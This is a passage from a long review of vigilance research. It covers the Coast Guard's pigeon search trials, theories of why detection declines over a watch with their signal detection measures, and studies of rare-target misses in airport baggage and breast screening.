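This time Simmons counted false alarms and found 3.9 per hour of searching. Some were correct reports of orange objects that the crew never saw. The rate is still too low for lucky pecks to explain the birds' success. Even if each pass of a target lasted two minutes, a generous estimate, a false alarm would occur during only about one pass in eight.

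False alarms take up a search crew's time. If the helicopter circled for three minutes after each one, 3.9 an hour would use up about a fifth of the flight. The birds would have to widen the sweep by about a quarter to make up for the lost distance. They probably would have done so with small floats, which they detected much more often than the crews did, but the gain would be less certain with larger ones.

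The equipment let the trainer filter out some of the random pecking. The signal lit only if the bird pecked enough times within four to seven seconds, and switches set the required number at four, six or eight. This threshold was a criterion in the sense of signal detection theory. Requiring more pecks would have filtered out more of the random pecking, but also any real detection that the bird reported with only a few pecks.

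One Coast Guardsman explained the pigeons' long attention span by saying they were "too dumb to get bored". Simmons writes that they remained reliable on flights that sometimes lasted more than three hours, but he doesn't compare early and late detection. On 69% of the test flights, however, at least one bird failed by his standards, which included missing two targets in a row and giving four false alarms within half an hour. The system kept working because the three birds had overlapping views and the other two continued to search. The figure of 85% therefore describes the team, and a lone pigeon would have done worse.

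The birds' reports may also have helped the crews find the target. When the reports were kept secret during the test, the crews failed to find the target in four of the 20 approaches. In 28 earlier training approaches, when they knew what the birds had reported, they failed only once. With so few approaches, the difference could be due to luck, but comparing crews with and without the birds' reports is more relevant to a rescue service than comparing birds with people.

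### The Coast Guard's own trial

The Coast Guard's Research and Development Center ran the most independent test in December 1982, off the coast south of San Francisco. Nash and Ketchen reported the results in July 1983. Each target was a reddish-brown board, four feet by eight, with a life jacket attached to imitate a survivor clinging to a capsized boat. The helicopter flew at 60 knots and an altitude of about 150 metres along tracks where the team had moored the targets. The lookouts again heard nothing of the birds' reports.

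| Test | Targets | Approaches | Pigeons | Crew | Crew heard the birds' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Small orange float | 89 | 90% | 38% | Yes |
| 1980 | Small floats, large buoys, life raft | 20 | 85% | 50% | No |
| 1982 | Imitation capsized boats | 24 | 83% | 67% | No |

The pigeons detected targets about equally well in every test, while the crews did better with larger targets. In an almost flat sea, both the pigeons and the lookouts in the 1982 trial detected all eight targets. In waves of two to six feet, the pigeons detected 12 of 16 targets and the lookouts detected eight. The pigeons also detected targets from further away, at up to 2.8 nautical miles compared with 1.5 for the lookouts. In the rougher water, the lookouts detected nothing beyond one mile.

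Pigeons and lookouts together detected 21 of the 24 targets. Of those 21, the lookouts missed five and the pigeons missed one. On this evidence, carrying both would help most in rough water, where survivors also most need to be found quickly.

To check whether luck could explain the pigeons' lead, Nash and Ketchen looked at the 18 targets that only one side detected or that one side detected first. The pigeons won 13 of them. If neither side were better, the pigeons would do at least that well 4.8% of the time, just under the usual limit of 5%. Including equally lopsided results against them doubles the figure to about 10%, so the evidence from this trial alone is suggestive. It is more convincing alongside the two earlier tests, which also favoured the pigeons.

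The two researchers called their work a rough evaluation and cautioned against treating it as definitive. But they noted that this was the first system the Center had tested that outdid human lookouts at finding very small targets by day in good visibility, and they expected it to have a larger sweep width. The pigeons also ignored several large ships with red or orange on them, including one that passed within 400 yards. The trial did not measure false alarms properly, and the researchers recommended another in which two helicopters, only one carrying pigeons, would search water seeded with targets and distracting objects.

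In this trial and the two earlier tests, people missed many small objects that a helicopter passed. None of the three measured the effect of time on task, so they don't show whether people miss more objects in the second hour than in the first.

### Why the project ended

The Coast Guard ended the evaluation before the analysis was finished. On 3 January 1983, two weeks after the last test flight and six months before the report, Rear Admiral Wiman wrote to the air station in San Francisco that the evaluation had ended on 1 January. He thanked the crews but gave no reason for the decision. Early impressions of the December flights may have influenced it.

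Later writers give different explanations for why the pigeon project ended. Scott (2001), in *Pigeons can help with searches at sea*, writes that officials thought the birds had limited uses and lacked flexibility, and that training both birds and people cost too much. We Are The Mighty, a popular military history site, blames federal budget cuts. The U.S. Naval Institute says only that the experiment ended in failure, which is misleading because the pigeons found more targets than people did in every test.

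Judging by the project's own papers, money and practicality were the most likely reasons. Minter described the funding as shaky around 1980, when it was shifting between the Navy, the Marines and the Coast Guard, and thought people's amused disbelief also affected the budget. The birds were cheap, but keeping them in practice took about two and a half hours of ground training for every hour of test flying. Simmons wanted a simulator to replace much of the training in the air, and considered it essential before any air station used the pigeons for long.

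The Coast Guard was also retiring the helicopter model that had carried the birds, and had ruled the chamber's mounting unsuitable for long-term use. Simmons advised against designing a new mounting until the replacement helicopters arrived. Continuing would therefore have meant paying for a simulator, a new mounting and more trials before the pigeons had made any rescues.

Foels had raised the most serious doubt in September 1978, in a letter that otherwise recommended continuing. He asked how often the Coast Guard would be searching for something orange. In most of the cases he had worked on, the boat had broken down and the people aboard were not wearing their life jackets, which were usually stuffed under the bow. Simmons replied that airliners flying over water, commercial ships and most private boats carried red, orange or yellow life jackets or rafts, and the project went on to train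 birds on all three colours. Neither man had figures for how often survivors displayed this equipment, and a pigeon trained on those colours would have been little help in finding a white boat among whitecaps.

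## What declines during a watch, and why: the dispute since 1961

A person who reports fewer signals late in a watch may have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or less attentive to the display. The trials at sea and most of the factory studies could not distinguish between these explanations because they did not track both hits and false alarms over time. Laboratory researchers have tried to do so since 1961 and still disagree.

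### Caution or lost sensitivity

The argument began at a symposium that the US Office of Naval Research paid for in 1961. Klein and Feltmate, in *The vigilance decrement*, recount how Donald Broadbent told the meeting that most studies had paid little attention to false alarms. He himself had taken them for guesses. On that view, an observer either detects a signal or doesn't, and sometimes says "signal" without having detected anything. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, a simple correction removes the lucky guesses:

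share of signals truly detected = (H − F) / (1 − F)

If false alarms are guesses, a small change in their rate hardly affects the hit rate. Suppose an observer truly detects 60% of the signals and guesses "signal" 5% of the rest of the time, for a hit rate of 62%. If guesses drop to 1%, the hit rate only falls to 60.4%. In signal detection theory, however, an observer with a hit rate of 62% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of 1.95. If that observer becomes cautious enough to cut false alarms to 1% at the same d′, the hit rate falls to 35%. A large fall in detection could therefore accompany a small drop in false alarms, which few researchers had counted.

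W. P. Colquhoun had already noticed that false alarms fell along with hits in some of his studies. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory then asked observers how confident they were in each report, and the answers did not fit the guessing model. Broadbent told the symposium that he strongly suspected the decline came from a change in the criterion, not in d′. Another participant said that practice had given his observers more hits and fewer false alarms, and assumed Broadbent would say their criterion had become stricter. Broadbent disagreed. A stricter criterion lowers both rates, so practice must have increased d′.

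Broadbent and Gregory concluded from experiments published in 1963 that observers grow more cautious over a watch, whether the signals are seen or heard. But their observers' hit rate did not fall, so the experiments showed growing caution without the decline in detection that caution was supposed to explain.

In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reached the opposite conclusion using a clock hand that moved continuously and occasionally paused. Sensitivity fell as the watch went on, even when observers knew how the signals were spread over time, and even in a forced-choice version, where they had to say which of several periods contained the signal. Observers who must always choose a period can't withhold a report, so growing caution cannot explain the decline in that version.

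Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with a flash of light every 3.5 seconds and a slightly brighter flash as the signal. They again found no fall in d′. They suggested that sensitivity falls only in tasks that need difficult adjustments of the senses. Klein and Feltmate doubt this, because Mackworth and Taylor had found that sensitivity fell at every level of difficulty they tried, and the difficulty of the flash task was in the middle of that range.

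Jane Mackworth's later experiments offer a better clue. When she used brighter flashes as signals, sensitivity fell if the flashes came quickly but not if they came slowly. In 1968 she found that sensitivity fell when people watched a continuously moving clock hand, but not when the hand jumped, as it did in Norman Mackworth's clock test. Caution or lapses therefore probably caused most of the decline on the original clock test, although the share of signals missed could not have shown this.

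### Fast events and comparison from memory

In 1970 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, and a colleague reviewed the evidence and found more than ten studies with no loss of sensitivity. The most consistent losses were in experiments using Jane Mackworth's moving clock hand. When Swets reviewed the evidence again in 1977, there were about 30 more studies, roughly half of them industrial. He concluded that observers consistently became more cautious over time, and that this often explained the whole decline in detections. When sensitivity (d′) did fall reliably, it fell by about 20%.

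A loss of that size would matter on a factory line. The inspector in the earlier worked example began with a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 2%, which give a d′ of 3.09. If d′ fell by 20% and false alarms stayed at 2%, the inspector would catch only 66% of the faulty parts.

Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies tried to predict which tasks would produce such a loss. They distinguished tasks by whether the observer can compare two things in view or has to compare one with memory. An inspector's task is simultaneous if each part can be held beside a perfect sample, and successive if the inspector has to remember what a perfect part looks like. In the studies they reviewed, sensitivity fell only when the task was successive and the events came fast, at least one every 2.5 seconds.

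Parasuraman tested this in 1979 with sounds. In the simultaneous task, people heard bursts of noise and had to report any that contained a tone. In the successive task, they heard tones and had to report any slightly louder than usual. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, and Parasuraman kept the share of signals about the same at both rates. Over three blocks of 15 minutes, hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, which suggests everyone grew more cautious. Sensitivity fell only in the successive task at 30 sounds a minute, where people had to compare tones from memory at the faster rate.

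Another explanation, which Klein and Feltmate suggest, is that the nervous system may respond less and less to a sound that keeps repeating. Repetition may also weaken the response to a slightly louder tone, because it closely resembles the ordinary tones. It may have less effect on a tone inside a burst of noise, which differs more from plain noise. But Parasuraman's second experiment, with pairs of flashing lights, makes this explanation less likely. The dimmed lights resembled ordinary flashes in both versions, yet sensitivity fell only when both lights dimmed together and people had to judge the change from memory, not when one stayed bright for comparison.

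In 1995, Judi See and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by the square root of the error term, which measures how much people's scores varied from period to period for other reasons. The average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. They concluded that losses of sensitivity were much more widespread than earlier reviewers had thought.

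The figure of 0.73 does not measure how many more signals people missed. Because it excludes stable differences between people, it tends to be larger than an effect measured against the spread of scores in a whole group.

The meta-analysis supported part of Parasuraman's rule. For sights and sounds that people had to compare from memory, the predicted effect rose from about zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. But it also rose to about 0.5 for letters and numbers that people could compare side by side, which the rule did not predict. In the other two kinds of task, faster event rates slightly reduced the effect.

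### The argument that the loss is an artefact

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of this evidence was worthless because of a floor effect, which makes growing caution look like lost sensitivity when false alarms are already close to zero. They wrote that most modern tasks are too short or too easy to produce enough false alarms.

Thomson and his colleagues tested the argument with an online task of about 12 minutes. Words appeared one at a time, and people had to report four-legged animals, such as "llama". For one group, all the other words were ones like "apple" and "phone". For another, some were lures, such as "canary" and "lobster", which were as common as signals and attracted more false alarms. When they used every word in the calculation, sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups. When they compared signals only with lures, caution still grew but sensitivity did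 not fall.

One common measure of sensitivity adds to the problem. Researchers often used A′ ("A-prime") because they thought it did not depend on the shape of the two curves:

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

In simulations from 2021, McCarley and colleagues showed that A′ falls when the criterion (c) moves away from neutral in either direction, even if true sensitivity is constant. An observer with a d′ of 3 scores 0.96 on A′ when c is 0, but 0.92 when c is 1. This false drop is about twice as large as the drop from 0.926 to 0.905 in one of the studies Klein and Feltmate cite. A corrected measure that McCarley and colleagues tested was much less affected by the criterion.

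Data from a large online and laboratory study by Luna and colleagues also support the artefact argument. Sensitivity seemed to decline among people who began with almost no false alarms, but not among those who began with a fairly high rate.

Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings Discussed in Thomson*, objected to both the argument and the experiment. Lures create three kinds of word instead of two, so a person may use one criterion to separate ordinary words from lures and another to separate lures from animals. Comparing only lures and animals leaves out most of what the person is doing. They also pointed out that floor effects distort measures of caution as well as sensitivity. This is true, but it weakens the case for both explanations and doesn't restore the evidence for lost sensitivity.

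They also objected that people had done the task online, wherever they liked, so the same five critics repeated it in a laboratory with 130 students. In *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018) report that the students grew more cautious, as before, but that their sensitivity rose during the task, whether measured by A′, by d′ or by comparing signals with lures. The students may have been learning to resist lures such as "lobster", which could hide a small loss of sensitivity. Still, the critics' experiment did not support the view that sensitivity had declined on this task.

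### Separating three changes

Hits and false alarms are only two numbers, so they cannot reveal changes in sensitivity, criterion and lapses all at once. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, got round this by using signals of different strengths. Their method plots the share of events that a person reports against the strength of each event, which gives an S-shaped curve. A later version of the model writes the chance of a report as:

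P(report) = (1 − λ) Φ[(x − k) / τ] + λg

Here x is the strength of the event, k is the criterion and τ is the amount of noise in the person's perception. The lapse rate, λ, is the share of events that the person judges without using the display, and g is the chance of reporting a signal during a lapse. Φ, the reverse of the z conversion, gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point.

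The three changes affect the curve differently. In the table, the observer starts with k and τ both equal to 1, and the faint, moderate and obvious signals have strengths of 0.5, 1.5 and 4.

| State of the observer | Faint signals reported | Moderate | Obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 31% | 69% | almost 100% |
| More cautious (k = 1.5) | 16% | 50% | 99% |
| Less sensitive (τ = 1.5) | 37% | 63% | 98% |
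| Lapses on 20% of events and reports nothing then | 25% | 55% | 80% |

Missing an unmistakable signal is the clearest evidence of a lapse in attention, because an observer who was merely cautious would still report it.

McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found more caution, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses in the last. Later studies found weaker evidence of lost sensitivity. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021), an online replication, found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of more caution, but very little evidence of lower sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, which used pairs of small marks at varying distances apart, reports no change in sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) registered their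 plan in advance and, in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decline to caution and lapses.

These four studies come from overlapping teams, so an independent analysis is especially valuable. In 2022, Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to existing data from 553 people who had watched for an arrow slightly out of line. Criterion and lapse rate changed clearly, but sensitivity did not. An ordinary analysis of data from the same large study had shown a fall in sensitivity, so lapses, like a floor effect, can make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not.

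The hit rate can stay nearly steady even as lapses increase, if practice makes up for them. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine they were guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, people saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether the set came from normal or malicious activity. Between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch, the lapse rate of the 180 people analysed rose from 5% to 7%. But their estimates of the numbers' average also became slightly more accurate, and the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point.

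In that model, people may still respond during a lapse. In the first block, they reported a signal in about 70% of supposed lapses, so they were pressing the key without judging the numbers properly. By the last block, the rate had fallen to 56%.

Skinner and Giesbrecht separated failures to respond from caution in a simpler way. In 2025 they proposed using a stream of images in which a few stay on the screen slightly longer than the rest, because people's detection of the long images falls within about three minutes. In the usual version, people respond only to long images, so a person who has stopped responding looks like one who judged every image to be short. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, therefore had people label every image "short" or "long". Ordinary images lasted 1.64 seconds, and the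 10% that were long lasted 2.04. Hits and false alarms both fell over time, and the criterion c rose by about 0.07 per five-minute block. Failures to respond also became more common, but they did not account for the change in c. The estimated change in d′ was −0.02 per block, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so a small loss remains possible.

Together, the experiments suggest that growing caution and lapses are both common, and that loss of sensitivity is smaller and less general than the 1995 meta-analysis implied. Sensitivity is still most likely to decline in fast tasks that rely on memory. Jane Mackworth's forced-choice result is also hard to explain by growing caution, although lapses could have contributed to it.

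The recent experiments also differ from real watches. Signals made up 20% of the events in the number task, and a 12-minute watch is short even by laboratory standards. Harry Jerison foresaw the problem decades ago, when the psychologist Don Norman advised him to change his experiments so that observers would make more false alarms. Jerison refused because he thought the near absence of false alarms might be part of what makes watching for rare signals difficult, and that a task with more of them would no longer be the one he wanted to understand.

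### Low arousal

Why people become cautious or stop attending is a separate question. In the 1950s the psychologist Donald Hebb argued that the brain needs varied stimulation to stay aroused. On this theory, a monotonous watch lowers arousal, and detection falls with it. Stimulants and changes of scene should therefore improve detection.

Amphetamine kept detection steady on the clock test, as the theory predicts. Nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine also reversed a similar decline in rats. Jumping spiders detected 57% of targets in roughly the first four minutes of a watch and 40% in the third such period, and caffeine made their decline smaller. But a drug can improve performance without reversing the cause of the decline, so these results don't show what that cause is.

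Researchers often take the pupil's resting size as a sign of general arousal. Martin (2022), in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, found that declining performance went with changes in the pupil's response to events, but not with its resting size. This fits a weaker reaction to the task better than the theory that general arousal falls.

Low arousal also does not easily explain why people do worse when events come faster, since a busier display should keep them more awake. Jane Mackworth explained this by habituation, in which the nervous system responds less to something that keeps repeating. Fast events give it more repetitions to get used to. Michael Posner later proposed that habituation occurs in fast tasks, lowering sensitivity to signals that resemble the repeated events, and that general alertness falls in slow ones.

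### Expecting fewer signals

James Deese proposed in 1955 that observers keep a running average of how often signals have come and use it to predict the next one. Angus Craig developed this into a precise explanation of why observers grow more cautious. He proposed that they adjust their criterion for reporting a signal until the number they report roughly matches the number they think there are. Beginners usually expect too many signals, so they report too many at first and then cut back.

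Suppose 20 of every 1,000 events are signals, and an observer has a constant d′ of 2.5. At first the false alarm rate is 4%, and the observer makes about 55 reports, of which about 15 are correct and 39 are false alarms. To bring the total down to 20, the observer has to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.9%. The hit rate then falls from 77% to 55%, even though the observer has lost no sensitivity or attention.

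Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found that reports tended to outnumber signals at first and then fall towards the number of signals. Colquhoun and Baddeley's practice experiments also fit this pattern, because detection declined most among people who had practised with frequent signals and then watched for rare ones. Fraulini and colleagues reply that Craig saw this matching of reports to signals as a result of poor training, and that it need not be typical.

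The theory has more trouble with watches that produce almost no false alarms. If observers make no false alarms and miss a few signals, they already report fewer signals than there are, so matching should lead them to report more. A defender can answer that people match their reports to the number of signals they think there are, and they can't count the ones they missed. Each miss would then lower their expectations further. The theory also doesn't explain why a half-hour break restored detection on the clock test, since people presumably don't forget in half an hour how rare the signals were.

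Giving observers correct expectations would also be a poor remedy. An observer who knew from the start that signals were rare would show no decline, but would detect only 55% of them throughout the watch. To raise the detection rate, a supervisor would have to plant extra signals or reward detections, and accept more false alarms.

### Whether to look

In 1963 Jerison and Ronald Pickett argued that a watcher repeatedly decides whether to attend. To see a signal, a person has to point the head and eyes, turn both eyes to the same point and focus. This takes effort, which is seldom worthwhile when signals are rare. The theory therefore predicts that people look less when there are many events for each signal, as Holland's key-pressing experiments and Jerison and Pickett's own results suggested.

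The increase in lapses in recent studies fits this theory well. The main objection is that detection also declines in listening tasks, where no one has to turn or focus. Jerison and Pickett could reply that people can stop attending to a sound without moving, but that makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can see the decision. The theory also doesn't explain why people who are still judging every image become more reluctant to call one long.

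### Exhausted or bored

Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that watching is hard work. On their theory, constant judgements use up mental resources faster than the person can replace them. A faster pace, fainter signals or a heavier load on memory should therefore make the decline steeper.

Much of the evidence from Parasuraman and See fits this account. People also find these tasks surprisingly taxing. The students in the laboratory version of the animal-word task reported more distress and less engagement after 12 minutes than before. According to Fraulini and colleagues, blood flow in the brain speeds up when a watch begins and then slows as performance falls, and it slows more in tasks that require comparison from memory. But someone who has stopped trying may also need less blood in the brain areas that do the task, so the slower flow could be a result of giving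 up rather than its cause.

Nobody has established what the resources are. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss a proposal that active brain cells run short of glucose, yet some studies found that low blood sugar had no effect on sustained attention. Quick recoveries are also hard to explain, because a store that takes half an hour to empty should not refill during a telephone call. Under the glucose proposal, recovery can be quick because certain brain cells hold a reserve of glycogen, a stored form of glucose, which the brain uses only when the task seems worthwhile. This explanation is still mainly a hypothesis.

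According to underload theories, by contrast, watching is too dull to hold people's attention. As they get bored, they respond mechanically or begin to think about something else. People do report more wandering thoughts as a task goes on, and in several experiments they did better when the task was more varied or when they had a second task. Warm's own group also reported supporting evidence in 1984. When people looked for pairs of digits that differed by no more than one, their detection rate fell over time. When the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, it gradually rose. However, other researchers could not reproduce the rise, and there is plenty of evidence that more demanding tasks make the decline worse.

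Thomson, Besner and Smilek tried to reconcile the two sides in 2015. They proposed that the amount of mental resources stays constant, but that the mind tends to drift to its own concerns unless a person controls it. This control weakens during a watch, so more resources go to unrelated thoughts. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues tested the idea in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022), using data from 617 people, who also had to judge the direction of an arrow while ignoring its neighbours. Control weakened along with detection, but the link between the two declines was fairly small, and another study found no loss of control over time. The theory also lacks a clear explanation of why control should weaken if the amount of resources stays constant.

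### The cost of doing something else

Robert Kurzban and his colleagues proposed that people working at one task unconsciously weigh what they give up by not doing others. The task feels like more effort as the alternatives become more attractive. On this view, an observer who misses signals after half an hour is still able to detect them, but looking at the display has come to seem less worthwhile than daydreaming.

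This explains why a telephone call or a visit from a colonel could improve detection so quickly. It also predicts that payment will help, and payment does help, but usually not for long. The men in Texas who earned 20 cents a hit did better for only 20 minutes. A defender could say that the men soon became too bored for 20 cents to matter, but almost any result could fit the theory if researchers work out the value of each activity only afterwards. A fair test would set the value of the alternatives in advance, for instance by leaving some observers with a telephone on the desk and others in an empty room.

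Wartime radar is less of a problem for the theory than it seems. Few activities could matter more than finding a submarine, but one more glance at the screen almost never revealed anything, so it had little value even when the patrol as a whole had a great deal.

### A problem that experimenters create

Peter Hancock went further in 2013 and called the decline "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, people fail at these tasks because someone else has designed them badly and imposed them. Left alone, people choose what to watch and stop when it no longer interests them. If he is right, the decline should shrink when watchers have more say over the task, and in at least one experiment, people did better when they controlled the pace.

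Hemmerich and colleagues accept that laboratory tasks are artificial but reply that detection also falls in realistic driving, surveillance and military tasks. This refutes the idea that the decline exists only in laboratories, but not Hancock's broader point, because employers impose badly designed tasks too. The spider evidence is also a weaker answer to Hancock than it seems, because experimenters imposed the task on the spiders. A more interesting comparison is with dolphins, which in a 2009 study went on detecting target sounds for 120 hours without a break, probably because they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time.

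### Where the remedies differ

| Explanation | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|
| Low arousal | Give stimulants, or vary the surroundings |
| Expecting few signals | Plant extra signals, or reward hits |
| Deciding not to look | Make signals hard to ignore, or looking more rewarding |
| Depleted resources | Give rest breaks, slow the pace, and put a standard in view for comparison |
| Boredom and mind-wandering | Add variety or a second task |
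| Cost of forgone activities | Raise the stakes, and remove tempting alternatives |
| Imposed, badly designed tasks | Let watchers set the pace, or redesign the job so that nobody has to watch |

Several of these remedies can be right at once. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that no single theory would cover everything, and Klein and Feltmate agree. An observer who is tired, bored and expecting nothing to happen may miss a signal for all three reasons. Rest breaks are a safe choice because they make sense under most of the theories, but their success is therefore weak evidence for any one of them.

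The two explanations conflict most sharply over extra work. A second task will make people miss more if watching exhausts them, but may keep them attentive if watching bores them. Luna and colleagues found in one experiment that detection declined under both a light and a heavy mental load but held steady under a moderate one. Later studies have not always reproduced this result, and nobody can reliably predict which load will be moderate for a particular person and job. An employer who wants to add duties to a watch would have to try them out and count the misses.

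## Airport and breast screening: rare targets in working conditions since 2005

Airports and breast screening programmes already count some of their misses. Airports insert artificial threats into the X-ray images of real bags, and hospitals learn in later years which women had cancer. Researchers can use these records to look for a decline in attention among trained people at their ordinary work. But they also have to allow for the rarity of the targets, which makes people miss a larger share of them from the start.

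### The prevalence effect

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published an experiment in which people searched for a target in crowded pictures, somewhat like X-rays of bags. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect.

The experiment did not measure a vigilance decrement, because it compared common targets with rare ones rather than early searches with late ones. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also points out that the signal in classic vigilance experiments was brief. A screening image stays in view until the person moves on.

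Wolfe and his colleagues thought that after many pictures without a target, people answer "no target" faster and faster, until they stop searching before they would normally have found one. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many misses were accidental key presses. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and half of them could press a key to take back their previous answer.

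| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Missed, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had noticed many of the tools but answered too fast to stop themselves. The corrections clearly helped, but the claim that they abolished the effect is too strong. Misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and with only ten people who each saw 20 of the rarest targets, a rise of that size could be due to chance. People also answered in under three seconds on average, and a slip of the finger is less likely when a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

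For the group without corrections, d′ comes out at about 3.7 at all three levels, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4. On these figures, people could tell tools from other objects equally well but became more reluctant to report one. However, each d′ depends on only four to seven false alarms, and on the assumption that the two curves have the same spread. Researchers who study baggage X-rays often drop that assumption, because it makes screeners appear to get better at spotting threats as threats become rarer. They use another measure:

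dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the curve for harmless bags divided by that of the curve for bags with threats. If the two standard deviations are equal, dₐ is the same as d′. With an s of 0.6, which is typical for baggage X-rays, sensitivity in Fleck and Mitroff's data drops from 3.3 to 3.0 as tools become rarer. The same misses can therefore be attributed to caution alone or partly to lower sensitivity, depending on the value of s.

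Trained people show the effect as well. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reports that specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a test session where it was common. A test session differs from clinical work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. An earlier radiology study by Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

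The rarity of each kind of target matters too, so a screener who regularly finds bottles and penknives may still miss a bomb. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

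The effect is hard to remove. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried remedies that included slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of common targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses to mind wandering. Their 60 volunteers searched for targets with a prevalence of 10%, far higher than any screener encounters.

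### The 20-minute rule

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport staff in the European Union who screen cabin baggage by X-ray "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then spend at least ten minutes away from the images, though they may do other work, such as searching bags by hand. The limit applies only while images arrive without interruption. Two recent amendments, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), left it unchanged.

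The 20-minute limit probably comes from laboratory vigilance research, but nobody seems to have documented this. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, cite only a conversation with an airport security expert. The question matters more now that some airports send the images to a separate, quieter room, because screeners there lose time walking to and from the checkpoint every 20 minutes.

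### Screeners who kept going

The first evidence from a working airport came from Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*. They used the airport's records of artificial threats in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Time on task made no difference overall. But Buser and colleagues report that when screeners judged more than 5.4 images a minute, the median rate, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The miss rate therefore more than doubled in half an hour. Buser's thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), mentions only a fall of two percentage points, so the size of the later drop is less certain. The records did not include false alarms, so they can't show whether the screeners had grown more cautious.

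In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had 71 professional screeners do an hour of simulated screening in a laboratory on each of two days, once with threats in 12.5% of bags and once with threats in half of them. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Detection did not fall in either group, and breaks made no reliable difference to it, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

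At the lower prevalence, each screener's score for 20 minutes was based on about 12 threats. That is too few to judge one person, but an average loss of ten percentage points across the 71 screeners would have been obvious.

Readiness to reject a bag did change. After the first 20 minutes, false alarms became rarer in the session with fewer threats and more common in the session with many. The researchers had told the screeners how common threats would be, but the screeners apparently adjusted fully only after experiencing it. This fits Angus Craig's theory of expectation. Working screeners already know from long experience how rare threats are, so this adjustment should matter less at an airport.

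The larger study by Buser and colleagues ran for four months at an international airport, in a room away from the checkpoint. The researchers randomly assigned screeners either to continue as before or to work for up to an hour, with permission to stop when their concentration lapsed. The 41 screeners who completed enough sessions judged 436,512 images.

| | Up to 60 minutes allowed | Usual 20 minutes |
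|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Artificial threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags rejected | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

Within the longer sessions, the hit rate did not reliably decline at the average rate of 8.7 images a minute, but at 12 a minute it fell as the session went on. Whatever the rate, screeners also became slightly faster and rejected slightly fewer bags over time. Buser and colleagues explain this with Rubinstein's theory that people save effort by hurrying and by saying "threat" less often. The boredom theory fits these results badly, since it predicts the worst decline when few images arrive.

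The event rate in this study was the number of images a screener had judged per minute since the session began, so it depended on the screener's pace as well as the queue. A screener who hurried would raise the rate and also miss more threats. Meuter and Lacherez found a decline at rates above 5.4 images a minute, but Buser and colleagues found none at a much higher average rate. The quiet room or the freedom to stop may explain the difference.

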